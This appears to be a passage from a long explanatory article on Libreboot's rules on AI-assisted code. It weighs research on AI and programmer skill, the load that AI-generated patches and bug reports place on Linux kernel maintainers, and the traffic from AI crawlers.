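| ReBIOS | CSMWrap, which is free | No |
| Fix for thinkpad_acpi support | Free firmware without one convenience | No |
| Changes to Libreboot's build scripts | The existing free scripts | No |

On this reading, the rule still applies to the code that Libreboot's own developers write, which is mostly scripts and configuration. The exception covers much more of the code they take from coreboot. Every port to a new mainboard replaces a manufacturer's firmware, so every AI-assisted port would qualify.

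Later repairs are harder to classify. Suppose Libreboot adopts AI-assisted memory code for Kaby Lake and a user reports that it fails with certain modules. An AI-assisted fix would not replace a blob, because the free code already has. But if the maintainers reject the fix and nobody writes another, the affected users may have to go back to FSP. An exception for the original code would probably have to cover its maintenance too.

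Libreboot's older rule on blobs supports the same conclusion. Libreboot (2023) states on a page about supported hardware that free software "must be used" wherever it can be. The rule doesn't distinguish between handwritten and generated code, so it requires Libreboot to use an AI-assisted replacement for a blob once that replacement works well enough.

Reverse engineering is also central to Asahi Linux's work, but the project chose differently and accepts that some Apple hardware may go longer without a free driver. A user who can't run Linux properly on a Mac can keep using Apple's system until someone writes the driver by hand, just as a T480 owner can keep using FSP. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on how long it is, and for the X61 it had lasted since 2007.

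## Whether relying on AI weakens programmers

Libreboot accepts AI-assisted reverse engineering only if a developer who understands the subject controls the work. Rowe believes AI is making such developers rarer. According to OpenNET, the November essay compares programmers who rely on AI to pupils who copy, and argues that these programmers stop thinking, lose the ability to understand code and can no longer solve unusual problems. The October ban rested partly on the same belief. Neither OpenNET nor Linuxiac mentions any research supporting it.

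The comparison with pupils who copy and never learn the material covers only part of the charge, which is also that skilled programmers who stop thinking lose what they learned long ago. A participant in an online discussion of AI and programming, bkuhn, warned of both, saying that AI could "atrophy the skillsets of experienced developers" and keep newcomers from ever developing those skills. If either happens on a large scale, free software projects could run short of people able to maintain them. The evidence on learning is better than the evidence on experts, and the evidence on future maintainers is the weakest.

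### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of which printed each passing second while other functions ran. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions on finding faults, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

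On average, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, but scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is a difference of 15 per cent, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent in its summary, but its chart shows about 65 per cent for the people who coded by hand. The chart fits the point difference better, since 50 per cent is 13.5 points and adding 4.15 gives 17.65, or 65 per cent. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

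Whether 4.15 points is a lot depends on how much scores vary from person to person. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Shen and Tamkin report a d of 0.738, so the standard deviation was about 5.6 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average hand-coder did better than about 77 per cent of the AI group, but in a random pair, one from each group, the AI user would still score higher about three times in ten. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point to 7.

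The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown. They suspect that the hand-coders learned from their mistakes. The median hand-coder ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, so fixing them required learning something that the quiz later tested.

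This result is discouraging for a beginner who wants to write firmware with an LLM. Python prints a message that names the error and the line, but a laptop with faulty memory code may show only a black screen. Someone who has let an LLM handle every earlier error will have had little practice at working out what went wrong.

The result is harder to apply to an experienced firmware developer. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years (though Anthropic calls them "mostly junior"), and the hand-coders did better on average at every level of experience. So veterans may also learn less about a new subject when they use AI, and an expert porting coreboot to an unfamiliar chipset still has some learning to do. But the quiz covered only Trio, which nobody in the study had used before. It could not measure whether the veterans were losing existing skills, or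 how much either group would remember a month later.

Two days after the paper came out, Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The paper doesn't show that AI users were slower, and a quiz on one library after an hour's work is a poor measure of how well somebody thinks.

### Asking for code and asking for explanations

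Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
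| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 AI users who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the hand-coders, while the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. On these figures, Rowe's comparison with copying fits the lower-scoring group well but hardly applies to the rest of the AI users.

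The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already more able or more curious may have asked better questions, while those who were struggling may have handed over the work. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the six patterns, and the groups are very small. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that thought matters more than manual effort.

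*AI Cosmos* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing tools instead of habits. It reports that people studying bar-examination material learned more with a purpose-built system than with a plain assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 1.05). The system's advantage over an LLM acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and could have been chance. So the kind of help probably matters, and an ordinary LLM that teaches may provide much of the benefit. Shen and Tamkin point out that ChatGPT and Claude Code already have learning modes.

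People have to want to use them, though. Someone who sends Libreboot a fix for their laptop's Bluetooth may have no interest in learning about firmware. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone. People also requested more help when it cost them less, and asking a coding assistant for a complete answer costs a programmer almost nothing.

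A project can make it a little harder for programmers to submit AI-written code without understanding it. LibreOffice's rule on explaining every line means that someone who has an LLM write a patch must then study it. Libreboot similarly requires trusted professionals to understand every line, but they have the least to learn. The experiment offers only slight support for such rules, because just two participants had the assistant write the code and then asked it about the result.

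Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and its assistant was a chatbot that now looks dated. Many programmers now give whole tasks to agents, which write and test the code. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way, because they no longer have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Newer models may also be better at explaining their work.

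Some evidence covers longer periods. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, learners spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them and later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things also changed during those years, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the decline.

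The longest study of programmers discussed here, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce any limit on AI use, so the study relies on signs of it in people's practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those on the rosters of two elite student competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among people who joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose practice records shifted further towards signs of AI use tended to do better than the others when working without AI.

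The paper's explanation is that competitions without AI let through people who use AI to practise more and stop those who use it instead of practising. These are correlations, and another explanation may be right. Still, it matters to any maintainer that two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted code and have learned very different amounts from making it. Heymans had shown his skill before using an LLM for the ThinkPad X61. A newcomer whose every patch is AI-assisted needs some other way to show skill, such as answering a reviewer's questions.

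### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Rowe's claim about talented specialists goes beyond what these learning experiments show. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure how well experienced programmers work without AI, have a random half of them use it for a year or more, and then test everyone again without it. The closest evidence for programmers comes from Codeforces, whose strongest competitors showed no slowdown. But they were still training for contests, which gave them a reason to keep practising that a professional with a deadline may not have.

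Surveys are more worrying but less informative. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, frequent users of generative AI said they made less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Shen and Tamkin object that such surveys can't establish cause. Effort is also a poor measure of skill, since people put less effort into things they do well. A programmer who put the saved effort into a harder part of the job would give the same survey answer as one who stopped thinking, as Rowe fears.

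For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE*, those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions involved in memory, attention and planning. They also had trouble recalling what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

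The lingering effects come closest to what Rowe describes, but they are not strong evidence. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the study's small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent results and lack of transparency. Lower brain activity is also expected while a chatbot is composing the text, and does not by itself indicate damage. Poor recall is unsurprising too when the chatbot wrote most of the essay. The findings do not show that a firmware developer who relies on AI would forget how to read a chipset's registers.

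Shen and Tamkin also describe research by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without technical training could do data-science work with AI but not after losing access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Their research shows how easily AI output can be mistaken for the user's own skill, but it doesn't show that AI weakens existing skills, because the consultants had no data-science skills to lose.

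Some apparent losses may also be changes in what programmers need to know. The engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, when they worked with AI. They also spent less time breaking problems into smaller parts, but they were getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. The paper leaves open whether breaking down problems is still an important skill for someone who directs an AI. Most programmers already can't write assembly language because compilers do it for them, and few people consider them worse programmers for that.

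This defence is weaker for firmware, where programmers still use the old knowledge. Skill at directing agents would not have been enough to catch the model's mistakes in the X61 port. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, and developers will have had less practice at correcting them.

However, correcting a model's work is also practice. Heymans still had to work out why the port misbehaved, which is much of what firmware developers did before LLMs. Experts who work this way may well keep the skills that matter most while typing far less code, but they probably won't if they accept any code that boots the machine.

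### Where future maintainers would come from

In *Personal computing*, Doctorow (2026) asks where free software's developers will come from if "vibe coding" (having an AI write software with little attention to the code) can fix everything. The essay begins with the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose early books were promising but flawed. Vinge could keep publishing while he improved because the book trade still tolerated such writers. After chain stores and distributors consolidated, one poorly selling novel could end a career.

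Free software has also let people become better programmers in public. A beginner sends a small, clumsy patch, a maintainer explains what is wrong with it, and the next one is better. Heymans, too, began as a hobbyist. If LLMs take over the small jobs, beginners will have fewer to learn from. Maintainers may also stop explaining things to strangers if they suspect that the strangers will paste the explanation into an LLM and send back its output.

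*Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) examines this problem in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects. It argues that generative AI disrupts this route into free software and makes mentors more important. In a small project like Libreboot, mentoring would take time away from reviewing patches because the same people would do both.

AI could also attract newcomers. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents said they used AI to learn about new technologies. One participant was "more willing to use new tooling I don't understand". A hobbyist with that attitude might try coreboot, which could otherwise seem too difficult, but might also contribute to it without ever understanding it. Many respondents found that AI made new technologies harder to understand.

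The X61 port shows why the effect on beginners is hard to predict. Nobody had managed to port coreboot to the X61 before, so Heymans didn't take the work from a beginner. Now that coreboot runs on it, some X61 owners may become interested in firmware, as Heymans did with the X60.

Current figures can't settle whether relying on AI weakens programmers. Newcomers were still joining coreboot in 2026, but their number doesn't show how many of them used AI, how much they understood or whether they will stay. Becoming a maintainer takes years, so a shortage that began in 2026 might not be obvious until the 2030s.

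*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not treat large-scale erosion of learning as proven, because experiments can test what people are able to do without AI only in small groups, and AI companies' usage data, which cover far more people, don't show what they have learned. Free software projects could fill a little of this gap because they keep public records for decades. Researchers could follow newcomers who disclosed their AI use and see how many were reviewing other people's patches five years later. The Linux kernel's abandoned tag would have helped with this if more people had used it.

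Even if Rowe is right, a ban at Libreboot could protect few skills. Contributors could still use AI at work and in other projects. Writing Libreboot's scripts and configuration by hand also teaches little about setting up memory or reading a blob. Contributors would learn that in coreboot, which has no such ban.

A ban meant to protect programmers' skills also depends on their wanting that protection. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. These participants were paid and had nothing to gain from learning Trio, so volunteers who care about free firmware would probably follow the rule more often. Libreboot might help such volunteers more than a ban does by setting aside some small fixes for beginners to write by hand, with a maintainer willing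 to explain their mistakes.

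## Whether AI-generated code costs maintainers more than it gives

Rowe believes AI is using up the time maintainers need to explain mistakes to beginners. OpenNET reports a complaint in the November essay that maintainers lose hours to AI-generated patches that turn out to be wrong or pointless, but gives no figures for Libreboot itself. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the Linux kernel, whose developers have argued publicly about the problem all year.

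### Cheap patches and expensive reviews

Before LLMs, people had to write even bad patches themselves. This limited how many they sent, and a contributor whose patch was rejected had lost an evening's work. An LLM can write the same patch in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it, work out how it affects the surrounding code and think of cases it misses. Careless senders now lose little time when a patch is rejected, so they have less reason to check their work.

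The effort of writing a patch also used to show commitment. Corbet described a newcomer who sent many machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the kernel's memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply. In the past, Corbet thought, someone who had written that many pages would at least have tried to defend them. Other contributors do reply, but have an LLM write the answer. Krzysztof Kozlowski, another kernel developer, complains that such answers are too long and too polite, and waste reviewers' time.

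AI-generated patches can leave a project worse off. Suppose a project receives ten patches a week and each takes 30 minutes to review. Half are good, and each good one saves the maintainers two hours of writing it themselves. Then 20 AI-generated patches a week start to arrive as well, and only one of them is good.

| Per week | Before | With the AI-generated patches | The same, if weak AI-generated patches take 5 minutes each |
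|---|---|---|---|
| Patches received | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Good patches | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Time spent on review | 5 h | 15 h | 7 h 5 min |
| Writing time saved | 10 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| Gain or loss | +5 h | −3 h | +4 h 55 min |

The project gets one more good patch a week, but its maintainers go from gaining five hours to losing three. On these figures, reviewing a batch of patches is worth the maintainers' time only if at least a quarter of them are good. If the maintainers can reject each weak AI-generated patch in five minutes, they lose almost no time, which is why Stoakes wanted them to be free to dismiss slop quickly.

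Volunteers may not have 15 hours a week for reviews. If they have six, they can review 12 of the 30 patches. If they choose those 12 at random, they would find two or three good ones, fewer than the five a week the project used to accept.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much a good patch is worth. Heymans's port to the ThinkPad X61 may have saved months of work, so maintainers could review hundreds of useless patches to get one like it and still save time. But such patches are rare, and this one came from someone coreboot's maintainers already knew.

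### The reviewer who stepped back

Stoakes works on the kernel's memory management, the code that allocates memory to programs. On 10 November he posted four patches to give up several of his reviewer roles, including those for core memory management and its Rust code, according to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026). He remained a maintainer of other areas. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his message, in which he apologises and says that the volume of AI-generated patches leaves him too little time to review code outside the areas he maintains.

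Stoakes told The Register that he used to see AI-generated work about once a week and later every day, and that it now made up "half of what I see in review", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Goodtech describes this half as slop. Stoakes does consider much of it bad, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". But his message to the mailing list was about volume, and good AI-generated patches need reviewing too.

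The figure of one half doesn't show how much his workload grew. His workload had doubled if people were still sending as many handwritten patches as before, but it may have grown much less if many of them had switched to AI.

Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, who also work on memory management in the kernel, supported Stoakes's decision. Developers working on the kernel's support for 64-bit Arm processors said that AI-generated patches had "slowed us down a little on the feature side", and they postponed some features planned for Linux 7.2, according to Phoronix's *AI/LLM Patch Craziness Having An Impact On ARM64 Linux Kernel Development*.

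Losing a reviewer also hurts good patches, because fewer people remain to read them. The kernel can absorb such a loss better than most projects, since companies pay many of its developers. Stoakes works for the chip designer Arm. Libreboot has only a few developers, so losing one would hurt it far more.

### Security reports and a deleted driver

Maintainers can put off a doubtful patch, but ignoring a report of a security flaw is risky, so they have to find out whether an attacker could reach the code and what damage could follow. Donaldson (2026), in *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time*, imagines someone who spends 30 seconds generating a report that takes a developer two hours to investigate and dismiss. Donaldson does not object to reports of bugs found with AI if the sender verifies the bugs and helps test a fix.

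In May, Torvalds wrote that AI bug reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes his complaint that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to the kernel's documentation, they often did so on the same day. The list's members spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier. Even an accurate, well-researched duplicate adds little. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* (2026) reports that similar problems led HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, to close or restrict schemes that paid for bug reports.

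Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, dealt with one set of reports by deleting the code they concerned, the vme_user driver. It gave programs access to VME, a 1981 system for connecting circuit boards in industrial computers. In June, a contributor proposed removing the driver as obsolete. Kroah-Hartman asked, "Are you sure there are no current users?" and reminded the contributor to check that the kernel still compiled.

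*GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that another removal patch reached the mailing list on 21 October and that Kroah-Hartman agreed to it the same day. On 27 November he asked Torvalds to merge it, saying that nobody used the driver, LLMs kept searching it for security bugs, and deleting it would save everyone the time. The patch removed 8,931 lines across 16 files and became part of Linux 7.4-rc5, a test version, two days later.

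AI was not the only reason for the deletion. The patch describes the driver as orphaned, and only Kroah-Hartman's request to Torvalds mentions AI. The request doesn't show what the LLMs had found, so some of the reports may have been correct. But even a correct report takes a maintainer just as long to check, and it helps no one if nobody uses the driver.

Kroah-Hartman had removed an old driver for Moxa serial hardware in August for similar reasons. In April, networking maintainer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting 18 working Ethernet drivers, about 27,600 lines, unless someone volunteered to maintain them. Such removals would be a worrying precedent for Libreboot, which supports several old ThinkPads. If coreboot's maintainers dropped old mainboards to avoid AI-generated reports, some people would lose support for machines they still use.

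### Faults that were really there

Kroah-Hartman also defends AI bug-finding. In March he told The Register that a few months earlier kernel maintainers had been getting mostly obvious slop, but that now "we have real reports". He had tried a crude prompt himself and got 60 possible bugs with fixes, and about two-thirds of the patches were right, according to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026).

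If each of the 60 findings took two hours to check, as in Donaldson's example, the maintainers would spend 120 hours and get about 40 correct fixes, or three hours per fix. That could be a good use of time in a program as widely used as Linux. But if four more people sent the same 60 findings, checking the 240 duplicates at ten minutes each would take another 40 hours, bringing the total to four hours per fix.

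Kroah-Hartman is stricter about routine corrections. Since August he has rejected LLM-generated patches for the kernel's staging directory, which holds unfinished drivers, unless they fix confirmed vulnerabilities. *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), a Russian report, explains that he leaves easy jobs there for beginners to learn from.

Many of the AI-found bugs elsewhere in the kernel were real. In August, Torvalds attributed the unusually large number of fixes in Linux 7.2's late test versions to reviews by AI tools (TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, 2026). By one count, the kernel was approaching 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release, and its maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" (Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*).

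Fixing a real vulnerability is useful work, even if the report arrives at a bad time. The fault was already in the code, and AI only made the repair happen sooner. Maintainers can't avoid this work by refusing AI-generated reports, because attackers can search the same code with the same tools.

The backlog of old faults may eventually shrink. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, on 8 November, Torvalds (2026) relayed a claim that fixes for bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, were now arriving faster than new bug reports. The claim came from Alexei Starovoitov, who leads bpf development. Torvalds did not think the same was true of most other areas and told readers not to expect it soon. Stoakes gave up his reviewing roles two days later. Even in bpf the relief may be temporary, since a better model could find faults that the current ones miss.

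AI can also do some of the checking. Late in November, Theodore Ts'o sent Torvalds a large batch of changes to ext4, a filesystem used by Linux. Rudra reports that most of the bug fixes were AI-generated and that most of the added code was tests for AI-generated patches. Torvalds objected to the size and timing but kept the batch. Other developers can run tests to check a fix, though it still needs review.

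The kernel's AI reviewer, Sashiko, comments on patches before or alongside human reviewers. Kozlowski objects to it much less than to contributors' LLM-written replies, because Sashiko's comments are labeled and he can ignore them. Stoakes considers AI more useful for reviewing code and finding bugs than for writing patches. A maintainer still has to check the AI's comments.

### What studies have measured

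The best-known experiment measured how long AI-assisted work takes the developer doing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks from projects the developers knew well. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

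That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a new round later in 2025, and developers from the first study appeared to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR considered the estimate unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Models have improved much since then.

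These experiments provide little evidence about review by other people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant. It examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, which at first mainly completed code as a programmer typed. Overall output rose, mostly because less experienced contributors produced more. Core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less new code of their own. This resembles what Rowe and Stoakes describe, where one group works faster and another does the extra checking.

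Maintainers still accept many AI-assisted patches. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 84 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent of a human-written set, and more than half of the merged AI-assisted requests needed no further changes. The merge rate is far above the break-even point of a quarter in the example. But these pull requests mentioned Claude Code, and people who disclose their tools may take more care. The merge rate also doesn't show how long the reviews took.

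TechPowerUp mentions an unnamed study in which as many as 25 per cent of new pull requests were reported to be slop. If the other 75 per cent were good, the example project would still gain time.

Accepted code can also create maintenance work later, which a reviewer who measures only the time until a patch is merged will miss. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared projects that had adopted Cursor with similar ones that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and the code's complexity by about 40 per cent, and both stayed high. Some of this may have come from having more code, and newer tools may do better.

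The balance is different when maintainers use AI on their own projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the old version's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 1,070 hours, or about 27 working weeks. A project that works at this speed has to rely on automated tests for most of its checking. But the people who chose the rewrite also have to maintain the result, so they have a strong reason to test it well.

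Libreboot's maintainers could benefit in the same way on a smaller scale, for instance by having an LLM update build scripts and then testing the scripts themselves. Automated tests would help less with memory code, which has to work on real hardware.

### Crawlers

AI crawlers, or scrapers, also use up projects' money and time, and Rowe compares their traffic to an attack. Codeberg has described how the load arises. Anyone can copy a whole repository, including its history, with a single command. According to Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues, the crawlers instead try to fetch every page of the website, including every filtered view of a list of bug reports and every file at each point in the project's history, even if the file hadn't changed.

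A project with 1,000 files and 5,000 recorded changes could have up to five million pages showing old versions of files, nearly all of them duplicates. Many of the crawlers' requests make the server search its database, which takes far more work than sending a stored page. Codeberg's administrators have to spend time on defences, and some of the resulting limits and blocks affect legitimate users.

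The Linux kernel's code server has a similar problem. Bots account for 98 per cent of requests to git.kernel.org, according to a headline on OpenNET. Search engines and automatic build systems also send bots to such sites, so not every bot belongs to an AI company. The share of requests is also an imperfect measure of load, because some pages take much more computing to produce than others.

Neither the October ban nor the November policy could reduce this traffic. Server operators have to use other means, such as blocking suspicious visitors or offering the data in a form that takes fewer resources to copy.
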